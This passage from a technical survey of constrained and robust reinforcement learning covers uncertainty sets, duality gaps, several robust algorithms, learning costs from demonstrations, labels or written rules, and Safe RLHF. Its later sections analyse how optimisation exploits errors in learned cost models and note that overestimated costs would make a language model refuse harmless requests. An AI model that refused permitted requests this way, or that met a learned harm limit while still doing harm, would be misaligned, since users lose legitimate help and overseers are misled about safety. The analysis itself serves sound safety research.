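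maximise min_{P∈U} J(π; P) subject to max_{P∈U} J_C(π; P) ≤ d,

where J(π; P) and J_C(π; P) are the expected reward and cost of policy π when transitions follow model P. If the true model is in the set, any policy that satisfies the constraint is safe in the real environment. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the worst model for reward need not be the worst model for cost, and this causes most of the difficulty.

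### When only the costs are uncertain

Suppose the transitions are known and each cost c(s,a) lies in its own interval. A policy's expected cost is the sum of these costs weighted by its occupancy measure, which is never negative, so the worst case for every policy sets each cost to the upper end of its interval. The robust problem is therefore an ordinary CMDP with these upper bounds as its costs.

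More complicated cost sets are still manageable. If the designer has a list of candidate cost functions, each adds one budget constraint to the linear program. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses occupancy measures to solve problems with uncertain rewards, without assuming that errors in different states are independent.

The shape of the set can still determine whether the problem has a solution. Model A understates the cost of the delivery robot's shortcut by 0.5, so a designer might allow for an error of 0.5 in every cost. The worst-case costs are then 0.5 for walking and 1 for both running and the shortcut. Even a robot that always walks has a worst-case cost of 0.5, which is over the limit of 0.2, so the problem has no solution.

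With a uniform margin of 0.1, walking costs 0.1 and the shortcut costs 0.6, so the robot can take the shortcut with probability 0.2. This is the correct policy, but only by luck, because the shortcut's true cost of 1 is well outside its interval. A better choice is a margin of 0.5 on running and the shortcut and no margin on walking, which the robot may have done safely thousands of times. The resulting uncertainty set contains the true costs and leaves the correct policy feasible.

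### Sets of transition models

When the dynamics are uncertain, the designer usually starts from a nominal model P₀, such as a simulator. The uncertainty set contains every model whose next-state probabilities are within a distance ρ of those of P₀ for each state and action. Common choices of distance are total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event, and the KL divergence.

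A total-variation set can include transitions to any state, even one that the simulator never reaches, but a KL set excludes any transition that the nominal model rules out, because the divergence Σ P log(P/P₀) would be infinite.

In the robot's problem, a modelled cost of 0.5 can stand for a 50% chance of a collision that costs 1. The next table gives the true cost of the best robust policy for several sets.

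| Uncertainty set | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.5 | No policy | No policy | No policy |
| KL, ρ = 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.0 |
| KL, ρ = 0.69 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Cost margin of 0.5, except for walking | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The total-variation set includes a model in which walking has a 50% chance of collision, so it fails in the same way as the uniform margin. A large enough KL set corrects Models A and B because walking still counts as safe under it, but so does Model C's shortcut. The margin on selected actions gives some protection under Model C, but only because the designer already suspected the shortcut.

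These sets also let the worst case vary independently for each state and action, a property called sa-rectangularity. It makes dynamic programming possible, because a policy's worst-case cost then satisfies

V_C(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ c(s,a) + γ max_p Σ p(s′) V_C(s′) ],

where p ranges over the permitted next-state distributions for that state and action. Without any such structure, even approximating the worst-case cost of one fixed policy is NP-hard, as Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, recall from earlier work. No known algorithm solves every NP-hard problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size.

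Treating the uncertainty in each state as independent leads to excessive caution. Suppose a robot crosses ten junctions, each with a nominal collision probability of 1% that could be as high as 3%. A rectangular set allows all ten to be at 3% at once, for an expected 0.3 collisions. If only one junction could be that high, the worst case would be 0.12 expected collisions.

Weaker assumptions can exclude some of these combinations. An s-rectangular set links the actions within a state, but the worst case for one state still doesn't depend on other states. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) instead builds transitions from a few shared factors, such as floor conditions that affect many states. Its worst cases are less extreme than those of s-rectangular sets and can still be computed.

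### Why the multiplier loses its justification

In an ordinary CMDP, the Lagrangian for a fixed multiplier is the value of a single decision process with reward r − λc. In a robust CMDP, the reward and cost terms may be evaluated under different worst-case models. Their sum is then generally not the value of any single process, so robust dynamic programming cannot optimise it. The proof of zero duality gap also fails, because it relies on a policy whose occupancy measure lies halfway between those of two others, and here the worst-case model that determines the occupancy measure changes with the policy.

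*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* proves that the gap can be positive by giving a two-state example. We can think of the states as working and charging. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step at work, and it must guarantee a minimum discounted time at the charger. From work, it can try to move to the charger, which succeeds with a probability between 25% and 75%. After one step at the charger, it returns to work.

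With a discount factor of 0.5, total discounted time is 2. If the success probability were known, reward would be 2 minus the time spent charging, and this linear relationship would leave no gap. But reward is lowest when attempts to charge succeed often, while charging time is lowest when they rarely succeed. An agent that never tries to charge is guaranteed a reward of 2 and a charging time of 0. One that always tries is guaranteed a reward of only 1.45 and a charging time of 0.22.

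The paper's numerical threshold is a charging time of 1, which no policy can guarantee, so this example uses 0.1 instead. The best policy tries to charge 42% of the time and has a guaranteed reward of 1.727. The dual problem gives 1.755, a gap of about 0.027. The gap is small, but the multiplier also can't be used to find the right policy. At its optimal value, about 2.45, never trying to charge and always trying are equally good, and everything in between is worse. In the delivery robot's problem, by contrast, the correct mixture was at least among the best policies at the optimal multiplier.

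Randomising only once, at the start, removes this gap. Suppose that with probability 0.55 the agent never tries to charge, and with probability 0.45 it always tries. This guarantees 0.1 of charging time and a reward of 1.755. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) restores duality by switching to a policy class of this general kind. The drawback is that the agent has to store a collection of policies that grows during training.

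Training may get stuck even without a duality gap. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem with two models in which the reward and cost gradients cancel at a bad policy. Every small change to that policy makes the Lagrangian worse, although a distant policy is better by at least 3γ/(16(1−γ)). With γ = 0.99, that is about 18.6 out of a largest possible total of 100.

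### The epigraph method

To avoid adding conflicting gradients, Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues turn the reward into another constraint. Their algorithm, EpiRC-PGS, sets a reward target y and searches for a policy that minimises the larger of two shortfalls:

max( y − worst-case reward, worst-case cost − d ).

If the result is above zero, the target is too high and the algorithm lowers it. Otherwise, the algorithm raises it. Each round halves the range of possible targets. Within a round, each policy update follows the gradient of the larger shortfall.

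For the delivery robot with correct costs, the search might start at y = 1, where the best compromise is a shortcut probability of 0.4 that misses both requirements by 0.2. At y = 0.5 the smallest shortfall is 0.033, and at y = 0.25 the robot can meet both requirements with room to spare. The targets converge to y = 0.4, the correct answer.

The paper wrongly claimed that this method always finds a nearly optimal policy, with a number of evaluations proportional to 1/ε⁴ for an error of ε, and it now has an erratum. The proof assumed that the inner search had no bad local minima, but Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues give a counterexample with two models and two actions. Always taking one action has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and always taking the other has a worst-case cost of 0.1, but gradient steps that start at the worse policy stay close to it.

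They also prove that finding a nearly optimal policy for a robust CMDP is NP-hard, even with an sa-rectangular set, and so is deciding whether any policy meets all the limits. Deciding this is easy with a single limit, because dynamic programming can find the lowest worst-case cost. The difficulty comes from having several limits whose worst cases differ. Uncertainty in the costs alone doesn't create these problems.

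EpiRC-PGS may still work well in practice. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues tested it on random problems with five constraints and ten seeds, using a set of five models, a KL set and a single known model. It quickly found a feasible policy with a good objective value in all three settings. The Lagrangian method failed to find a feasible policy with the KL set, and averaging its policies failed with the five models.

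### RNPG: one objective instead of a search

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, remove the search over targets. They express the objective as a non-negative cost J₀ to be minimised, and their method, robust natural policy gradient (RNPG), solves

minimise max( J₀/K, J_C − d ),

where both J₀ and J_C are worst cases and K is a large constant. With several limits, the second term is the largest excess. When the policy is well over a limit, that excess is the larger term, and the update reduces it. When the policy is within every limit, the update improves the objective. A KL penalty keeps each update small.

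The combined problem differs slightly from the original. For the delivery robot, J₀ can be 2 minus the reward. With correct costs and K = 50, the two terms are equal at a shortcut probability of 0.231, so the robot settles slightly over the limit of 0.2. A larger K reduces the excess, and subtracting a safety margin ξ from the limit can remove it.

With such a margin, Ganguly and colleagues prove that RNPG finds a policy within the limits and within ε of the best reward after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε². But the result needs three strong assumptions:

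- The best policy must itself be below every limit by at least ξ. This fails for the delivery robot, whose best policy uses the whole limit. An alternative theorem drops this condition but allows a violation of ε and needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ updates.
- For some β below 1, every model in the set must satisfy γP(s′|s,a) ≤ βP₀(s′|s,a). The paper presents this mainly as a requirement that the nominal model include every possible transition. With γ = 0.99, however, it also means that no transition can be more than about 1% likelier than in the simulator, in relative terms.
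- One policy must solve the combined problem from every starting state at once. This is restrictive because the best action in a later state can depend on how much cost the agent had to incur to get there.

These assumptions make an efficient algorithm possible despite the hardness result. The method also needs a subroutine that accurately estimates each policy's worst-case values, which takes on the order of 1/ε² samples per update for common uncertainty sets.

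The experiments did not enforce the assumptions, and they used K = 50. RNPG was the only method to find a feasible policy in a task where a swimmer crosses an increasingly dangerous river. On random problems with 15 states and 20 actions, both methods found feasible policies, and RNPG's had higher reward. The next table compares running times in seconds, with EpiRC-PGS limited to ten targets and 100 updates per target.

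| Task | RNPG | EpiRC-PGS, γ = 0.9 | EpiRC-PGS, γ = 0.99 | EpiRC-PGS, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River swim | 48.6 | 190.5 | 228.7 | 290.2 |
| Random problems | 78.4 | 290.2 | 316.2 | 453.1 |
| Modified Frozen Lake | 160.3 | 453.7 | 561.5 | 620.1 |
| Garbage collector | 177.1 | 344.9 | 400.1 | 489.5 |

RNPG was between 1.9 and 6 times faster than EpiRC-PGS. The ratio depends on how many targets and updates EpiRC-PGS gets, but dropping the search plausibly saves time. Ganguly and colleagues add that a noisy evaluation can send the search in the wrong direction, and that this becomes more likely as the state space grows. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same combined objective to limits on the highest cost at any point in a run, using PPO to handle continuous actions.

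### Rectified Robust Policy Optimization

Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO) also avoids multipliers, but it switches between goals by explicit rules. At each round, it estimates the policy's worst-case reward and costs, then does one of the following:

1. If a cost is over its limit by more than a tolerance, it updates the policy to reduce that cost.
2. If the costs are acceptable but the reward is below the current target, it updates the policy to raise the reward.
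3. If everything is acceptable, it saves the policy and makes its reward the new target.

The printed algorithm doesn't change the policy in the last case, so the next round would reach the same result. The implementation presumably takes another reward step or raises the target a little more. RRPO differs from CRPO, an earlier method, mainly in saving the best feasible policy. CRPO switches between reward and cost updates and picks its final policy at random from the feasible ones. The rewards of RRPO's final policies varied much less than those of a robust version of CRPO.

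The RRPO paper proves that the reward shortfall and the constraint violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds, but only down to a floor proportional to c, the largest total-variation distance between any two models in the set. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the designer is very unsure about the environment, which is when robustness matters most. The guarantee also requires every policy to visit every state often enough under its worst model. An earlier version of the paper omitted the floor because of an error that was later found in peer review.

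In a small grid world, the agent could take a short route past dangerous squares or a longer, safer one. Its moves were deterministic in training, but it sometimes slipped in testing. RRPO learned the longer route and CRPO the shorter one. In a task where a car must climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit, RRPO incurred much less cost than CRPO when gravity rose from 0.0025 to 0.003. On a simulated running robot with an energy limit, RRPO got more reward than a robust multiplier method. A robust method without constraints got the most reward but exceeded the energy limit.

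In Ganguly and colleagues' pole-balancing test, the robust version of CRPO failed to meet the constraint, and only their own method met it.

### Trust regions under model mismatch

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) adapts the trust-region approach. Its algorithm, Robust Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), first searches for the model that gives the current policy the lowest reward and improves the policy within a KL trust region. It then searches for the model that gives the highest cost and projects the new policy onto the set of policies predicted to meet the cost limit. Each search adjusts the model's parameters by gradient descent, so the method can handle continuous states.

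The worst models change with the policy, but the predictions are calculated as if those models stay the same during the update. This adds a new source of error to CPO's surrogate. Sun, He and colleagues bound the total error, but their bound is far looser than CPO's. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and four actions, it allows a violation of more than 400,000, although the constrained total cannot exceed 100.

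In experiments, RCPO met the constraint on all three small finite problems, and on two of them, a gambling problem and Frozen Lake, it was the only method to do so. R3C, from Mankowitz and colleagues, failed on both. It evaluates policies under the worst model but improves them with an ordinary update, so its failure is some evidence that robust evaluation is not enough. In a larger task where a simulated robot gathers objects, RCPO met the constraint under Gaussian noise and earned much more reward than CPO.

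### Policies that remember what they have spent

All these algorithms choose actions from the current state alone. This loses nothing in an ordinary CMDP, because for any policy there is a state-only policy with the same occupancy measure. But the two are only guaranteed to match under a single model. Ganguly and Ghosh (2025) prove in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP* that when the model is uncertain, a policy that also uses past costs can do strictly better, even if the uncertainty set is rectangular.

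Memory also makes it necessary to specify when the adversary can choose the model. A static adversary picks one model before the episode, while a dynamic adversary can pick a new one at each step based on what has happened so far. Ganguly and Ghosh give a policy that exactly meets its constraint against a static adversary but violates it against a dynamic one. They use the dynamic version, which is more cautious.

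Their algorithm, Robust Constrained Value Iteration (RCVI), adds the remaining budget to the state, much as ProSh does. It then works backwards from the end of the episode and solves a small linear program for each combination of state and budget. The number of simulator samples needed for a violation of at most ε is, up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the set, proportional to

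|S||A|H⁵/ε²,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and H is the episode length. This is the first such bound for robust CMDPs that doesn't assume a ready-made policy optimiser. The fifth power makes it demanding. For 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and an error of 1, the expression already equals 3.2 billion.

The reward guarantee is also weaker than it first appears, because RCVI provably earns within ε of only the best policy that meets the limit on every possible run, not just on average. For the delivery robot, that policy always walks and earns nothing. RCVI may do better, because its linear programs limit only the average cost. With a total-variation set, the adversary can move the agent to any state, so there may be no policy that meets the limit on every run, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply.

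### Averaging over the worse models

A less extreme option is to assign probabilities to the models and give more weight to the harmful ones. Queeney and Benosman (2023) do this with risk measures in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that this is equivalent to a particular kind of robust problem, but their algorithm doesn't have to search for a worst-case model and needs data from only one training environment. In simulated control tasks, their policies remained robust and safe across a range of perturbed test environments.

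Suppose five equally likely simulators give the robot's shortcut costs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the constraint uses the average cost, 0.6, the robot can take the shortcut on 33% of trips. If it uses the worst-case cost, 1, the robot can take it on 20%. Averaging over the worst 40% of the probability, which here means the two highest costs, gives 0.9 and allows 22%. This earns slightly more reward than the worst-case constraint but protects slightly less.

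The result then depends on the probabilities as well as on which models the designer includes. If the designer gave the most pessimistic simulator a probability of only 5% and divided the rest equally, the average over the worst 40% would fall from 0.9 to 0.77, while the worst case would still be 1. With the lower average, the robot could take the shortcut on 26% of trips.

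## Cost functions that are incomplete or learned from people

If the cost function leaves out a harm, the predicted total will leave it out too, even with a perfect critic and exact dynamics. Interval costs give some protection, but only for actions the designer already suspects of causing harm. The alternative is to learn the costs from people's demonstrations, labels or written rules, but each of these sources has gaps too.

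### Why optimisation finds the gaps

A constrained policy favours the actions that earn the most reward per unit of modelled cost. If the cost model underrates a hazard, that ratio rises and the policy chooses the hazard more often. Suppose the delivery robot can choose among several shortcuts, each with a reward of 2 and a true cost of 1, and the cost model puts their costs between 0.5 and 1.5. Even if the errors average to zero, the robot picks the shortcut with a modelled cost of 0.5 and takes it on 40% of trips, which brings its average modelled cost to the limit of 0.2. Its average true cost is 0.4, twice the limit. The same selection effect biases critics, but here new experience doesn't correct it, because the agent records the wrong costs.

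A stricter limit can even increase the harm, by pushing the robot from a hazard the cost model covers to one it omits. Suppose running earns a reward of 3 at a correctly modelled cost of 1, while the shortcut earns 2 and has a true cost of 2 that the model omits. Without a limit, the robot always runs, at a true cost of 1. With a limit of 0.2, it runs on 20% of trips and takes the shortcut on the rest, which raises the average true cost to 1.8. With a limit of zero, it always takes the shortcut, at a true cost of 2.

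Stronger optimisers may find these gaps more reliably. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, it was the larger models that learned to stop cars from merging.

### Inferring constraints from safe demonstrations

Inverse constrained learning starts from people who already behave safely. It usually assumes a known reward, so if a demonstrator passes up a more rewarding option, a hidden constraint is the likely reason. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, describe a common version that alternates between two steps:

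1. Train a learner to maximise reward within the current estimate of the constraint.
2. Choose a new cost function that assigns as much cost as possible to the learner's behaviour and as little as possible to the expert's.

Step 2 amounts to training a classifier to distinguish the learner's states from the expert's. With unlimited data, the best classifier is

ĉ(s) = log( ρ_learner(s) / ρ_expert(s) ),

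where ρ(s) is the share of time spent in state s. The learned cost is infinite in states that the learner visits and the expert never does.

Qadri and colleagues prove that the constraint learned from a safe expert covers both the failure states and every state from which failure is inevitable, because the expert avoids them all. In safe control theory, this larger set is called the backward reachable tube. The proof assumes an exact solver and an expert random enough to visit every state outside the tube.

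The tube depends on the demonstrator's equipment. In the emergency-braking example, a car needs 40 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so a constraint learned from its demonstrations would mark every closer position at that speed as unsafe. A car with brakes twice as strong needs only 20 metres, so the constraint would make it needlessly cautious. Applying the constraint to a car with weaker brakes could be dangerous if a shield checks only the current state, because the car might be unable to stop by the time the shield intervened.

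Qadri and colleagues simulated a car that had to avoid a circular obstacle, and learned the constraint from about 200 demonstrations with different starting points. For both an agile car and a less agile one, the learned constraint resembled the tube that a numerical solver computed. They attribute the remaining errors to areas that few demonstrations covered.

Demonstrations reveal more about what to avoid than about the size of a cost. In the delivery robot's original problem, where running earns 1 and the shortcut earns 2, an optimal demonstrator takes the shortcut on 20% of trips. This shows that the shortcut costs five times the limit, but it doesn't determine either number. The demonstrator never runs, which shows only that running costs at least half as much as the shortcut. If it cost less, running would earn more reward per unit of cost. A hazard that offers no reward leaves no evidence,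 because the demonstrator would have avoided it anyway. If the demonstrator avoids a street because it is noisy, but the reward function ignores noise, the method will learn a hazard that doesn't exist.

Learning a constraint can also be dangerous, because the learner may have to violate it to discover it. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, point out that the main offline method avoids this exploration but needs a second dataset from policies that may be unsafe. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, needs only safe demonstrations. It fits a dynamics model to them, generates nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treats that behaviour as evidence of what the constraint forbids, without carrying it out.

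The training loss also uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard equations for a constrained optimum. If a small change in the expert's behaviour would earn more reward, an active constraint must be preventing that change. The loss therefore penalises any part of the reward gradient that neither the constraint nor the dynamics can account for. It also penalises any predicted constraint violation in the demonstrations.

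In simulated robot control, the method was safer and used less data than leading offline methods. But it assumes that the demonstrations are locally optimal. If a demonstrator misses an easy gain, the method may treat harmless behaviour as forbidden. An inaccurate dynamics model could cause the same error by predicting gains that aren't available.

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) combine reward and estimated safety in one action value, so their policy can balance caution against pursuing high-reward runs that may contain unsafe steps.

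### TraCeS: assigning blame within a run

Labels can cover unsafe behaviour that no expert would demonstrate. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, use a single label for each run or part of a run, safe or unsafe. Their method, TraCeS, knows neither the cost of each step nor the limit. It estimates the probability that a run is safe as a product of scores between 0 and 1, one for each step:

P(safe) = p₀ × p₁ × … × p_T.

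Training adjusts the scores until their product predicts the labels, using cross-entropy loss. A score near 1 means that the step did little to make the run unsafe, while a score near 0 means that it contributed a lot. Each step's score depends on what happened earlier, so the model keeps a learned summary of the run, which the policy and cost critic also receive.

The policy then treats −log pₜ as the cost of step t. The constraint, which an ordinary multiplier can enforce, is

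E[ Σ γᵗ log pₜ ] ≥ log 0.9.

Without discounting, the logarithmic constraint is stricter than its aim of making at least 90% of runs safe. Suppose every shortcut trip is labeled unsafe and walking has a score of 1. A plain 90% rule would let the delivery robot take the shortcut on 10% of trips. The logarithmic constraint allows only 2.3% if the shortcut's score is 0.01 and 1.5% if it is 0.001, so it tightens as the model becomes more confident that the shortcut is unsafe.

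Discounting has the opposite effect. With γ = 0.99, a step that comes 500 steps into the run and cuts the probability of safety to below 1% may add only about 0.03 to the discounted cost. The limit is 0.105, so the policy could still satisfy the constraint. Limiting the undiscounted sum avoids this problem.

The experiments used 12 simulated tasks, eight seeds and a hidden cost limit of 25, and a script supplied the labels. The next table gives mean reward, then mean true cost, on eight of the tasks. PPO-Lag had access to the true costs and limit. The cost-and-budget model is a simpler alternative that learns a cost for each step and one overall limit.

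| Task | PPO-Lag | Cost-and-budget model | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 40.2 / 25.3 | 43.2 / 16.2 |
| PointCircle2 | 41.7 / 29.1 | 40.2 / 22.7 | 41.1 / 19.8 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 18.0 / 28.2 | 17.4 / 11.3 |
| CarCircle2 | 16.2 / 28.3 | 15.3 / 44.0 | 15.2 / 11.9 |
| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 3,097 / 20.3 | 2,885 / 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,624 / 99.7 | 2,373 / 22.4 |
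| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,620 / 284.2 | 1,611 / 17.1 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,491 / 16.7 | 2,211 / 24.1 |

TraCeS met the limit on all 12 tasks, but it earned less than PPO-Lag on seven of the eight tasks in the table. The simpler model may have failed because the labels can't determine a run's total cost or the budget, since adding the same amount to both leaves every prediction unchanged.

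The learned cost usually peaked when the accumulated true cost reached the limit of 25, and it was low during stretches without any true cost. If a run contains many equally harmful collisions, the one that crosses the limit is therefore assigned most of the learned cost. The learned costs are enough to enforce the original limit but would be misleading under a different one.

TraCeS can discover a hazard that nobody has named, as long as the labellers notice that something went wrong in the run. It can't separate two hazards that always occur together. The labels came from a script that made no mistakes, whereas people would make some.

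Low and Kumar trained the model to about 95% accuracy before reinforcement learning began, then kept retraining it on newly labelled runs because the policy's behaviour changes. Retraining lets people correct the model when the policy moves towards a hazard that the model underrates. The method required about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled runs per task in the table.

### OSIL: learning from non-preferred runs

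An agent that learns from a fixed dataset can't request new labels as its behaviour changes. *OSIL* uses two sets of recorded runs that include no reward or cost values. The smaller set contains 50 non-preferred runs, which earned high reward but broke the safety constraints badly. The larger set, called the union dataset, contains high-reward runs with varying costs.

The cost model gives each step a value between 0 and 1, and C is the discounted total for a run. Training raises the modelled probability that a non-preferred run N is costlier than a union run U:

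exp(C(N)) / ( exp(C(N)) + exp(C(U)) ).

The method uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to learn scores from comparisons. A second loss trains the model to give steps from the same run similar internal representations. The policy then imitates the union dataset, with a penalty that discourages actions with high predicted future cost.

The comparison depends only on the difference between two total costs, so adding the same constant to every step's cost wouldn't change the result for segments of equal length. The learned costs can therefore help estimate which direction reduces cost, but not reliably whether a policy meets a cost limit. OSIL's final training objective contains no cost limit, and the strength of its penalty depends on whether the policy's actions look costlier than those in the dataset.

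The tests used six tasks and five seeds. OSIL was about as safe as a constrained method with access to the true rewards and costs. The cost model recovered the true total costs on Walker2d, Ant and PointCircle2, but only partly on Swimmer, PointGoal1 and PointButton1. Replacing the learned costs with the true ones made almost no difference on the three speed-limited tasks and improved performance on PointCircle2. On PointGoal1 and PointButton1, policies trained on the learned costs still had low costs but earned less reward than those trained on the true costs.

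One possible reason is that the non-preferred runs also earned more reward on average than the union runs on all six tasks (4,007 versus 2,810 on Walker2d). A model that learns only from comparisons between these sets may penalise high-reward behaviour as well as dangerous behaviour.

OSIL also depends on which dangers the non-preferred runs contain, and the paper acknowledges that the agent may fail to avoid undesirable behaviour that is missing from the data. On PointCircle2, performance fell gradually as the number of non-preferred runs dropped from 50 to 5. With 20% of the non-preferred runs mislabelled, OSIL still outperformed the methods it was compared with. But when the non-preferred set also included low-reward runs, none of the methods learned a safe policy on either of the two tasks tested.

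### Turning a written rule into costs

People can often describe a danger without having recorded an example of it. PROCO, the method in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), gives a language model a written safety rule and a description of the agent's observations. It instructs the language model to write a Python cost function that is somewhat stricter than the rule. PROCO accepts the function if it flags every one of 100 known unsafe samples and between 10% and 30% of the safe data. Otherwise, the language model gets feedback and tries again, up to ten times.

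In one task, the rule was that coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard or touching a pillar was unsafe. The first cost function flagged only 2% of the safe data, and the second flagged 40%. The third treated anything within 0.45 metres of a hazard or 0.6 metres of a pillar as unsafe.

A correctly stated rule can still produce the wrong costs. In one example, a walking robot's speed limit applied to speed during a step, but the observations recorded speed only at the end of the step. The cost function missed two of the 100 unsafe samples with a 5% safety margin and one with a 10% margin, so the language model raised the margin to 15%.

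PROCO also has to find states that are still safe but from which a violation is inevitable. It trains several dynamics models on the safe data and uses them to simulate dangerous outcomes. It then learns a value

Q_h(s,a) = (1−γ) h(s) + γ max( h(s), V_h(s′) ),

where h is positive in unsafe states and not in safe ones, and V_h(s′) is the lowest value available from the next state. For simulated data, PROCO uses the worst next state that any of the models predicts. The maximum carries a future violation back to earlier states. This approximates the same tube that demonstrations reveal, but because PROCO keeps the rule separate from the dynamics, a designer could reuse the rule with a different robot.

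Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three offline methods and tested them on 17 tasks with three seeds, after removing the unsafe samples from the training data. A normalised cost of 1 or less counts as safe.

| Base method | Reward / cost alone | Safe tasks | Reward / cost with PROCO | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 / 10.70 | 0 | 0.14 / 0.60 | 15 |
| CAPS | 0.38 / 4.96 | 1 | 0.11 / 0.69 | 12 |
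| LSPC | 0.38 / 6.99 | 2 | 0.19 / 1.44 | 8 |

PROCO made all three methods much safer but reduced their reward by at least half. For FISOR, the average cost rose from 0.60 to 1.51 without the instruction to be strict, and to 1.45 without the checks and feedback. So the reported safety depends partly on 100 examples of violations, although the training data contain none. Simulating five steps ahead instead of one raised the cost to 4.41, mostly in navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn.

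A written rule can cover a hazard that never appears in the data. For example, a rule that covers the busy area corrects the omission in Model C, although a zero-cost requirement would then make the delivery robot always walk. If the rule's author forgot a hazard, the 100 unsafe samples help only if they include it. Xue and colleagues add that the agent's observations must contain enough information to calculate the cost, and that language models can still make mistakes despite the checks.

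### Language models trained with a learned cost

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's comparisons of responses to train a reward model. Safe RLHF, introduced in 2023, trains a reward model on judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgements of harm. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the resulting problem as

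maximise E[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[ c(x,y) ] ≤ τ,

where x is a prompt, y is a response, τ is the cost limit and the KL term keeps the policy close to a reference model, π_ref. Treating a complete response as one action leaves no environment dynamics to get wrong, so errors in the learned cost function matter even more.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for training its cost model with a combination of Bradley–Terry comparisons and a classification loss. A comparison forces the model to give one response a higher cost, even if both are harmless. In two examples, responses labelled safe received scores of 0.80 and 0.70, which counted as unsafe. The paper's own cost model, a fine-tuned language model, gave them 0.05 and 0.35.

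Two selected examples show that the error occurs but not how common it is. Both are also overestimates, which would make a language model refuse harmless requests. Underestimates are more dangerous, because training would favour the harmful responses that the cost model misses.

The paper also uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier. As with FCPO, a fixed penalty can be too weak if the cost model understates every cost.

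### Over-optimising a learned cost

Over-optimisation occurs when training improves a model's score more than the quality that the score is meant to measure. A simple calculation shows how this affects a cost limit. Suppose the true costs of the reference model's responses have a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 1. The cost model adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the policy moves only as far from the reference model as it must to meet the limit τ, its true average cost is

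τ + (m − τ) σ² / (1 + σ²).

With m = 2, τ = 0 and σ = 0.5, the predicted cost falls from 2 to 0, but the true cost falls only to 0.4, or to 1 if σ = 1. The true cost falls less because training favours responses with low predicted cost, and while some of these are less harmful, others only look less harmful because of the cost model's errors. The cost model was unbiased on the reference model's responses, so testing it on those responses would not predict the violation.

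In this example, further training still reduces true harm, but by less than predicted. The outcome can be worse if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. The lowest predicted costs may then be due mostly to errors, and further training may barely reduce true harm.

Detecting errors in a learned cost model requires a judge that is independent of the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) plots the helpfulness and harmfulness of test responses, but as scored by its own trained reward and cost models. Such a plot can show whether a policy meets the learned limit, but not whether people would judge its responses harmless. Regularly collecting new human judgements of the current policy's responses, as TraCeS does with new runs, would help detect these errors and correct the cost model.

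### Alternatives to a limit on average harm

A limit on average cost is especially weak when costs can be negative. Suppose positive costs mean harmful responses and the limit is zero. A language model could meet the limit by giving harmless responses with a cost of −1 on 90% of prompts and harmful ones with a cost of 9 on the rest. If it lowered the cost of its harmless responses further, it could do more harm and still meet the limit.

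The high-confidence method, HC-RLHF, addresses a different problem. A measured average cost may be below the limit by luck, so the method requires the constraint to hold with high probability. With 1,000 test responses and a standard deviation of 1, a 95% confidence margin on the average is about 0.05. But if the cost model underestimates every cost by 0.3, a policy could pass with a true average almost 0.25 above the limit.

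*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes two other successors. RAD replaces the limit on average cost with a dominance constraint on the distribution of costs. The simplest such constraint requires the share of responses above any given cost to be no larger than in a reference distribution. This prevents harmless responses from offsetting harmful ones. SafeDPO keeps the safety constraint but replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning.

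The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model's weights unchanged and adjusts the balance between reward and cost as the model generates a response. This could make the balance easier to change after deployment, but a harmful response with a low predicted cost would still look safe.

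## Benchmark comparisons across the methods

The delivery robot problem shows which way each error pushes a policy, but not how large the effects are in realistic tasks. Most of the evidence on their size comes from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks used in many of the studies above. Agents in Safety-Gymnasium train on the true cost, so its rankings mainly reflect how well methods handle noisy estimates of a correct cost.

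### Tasks and cost signals

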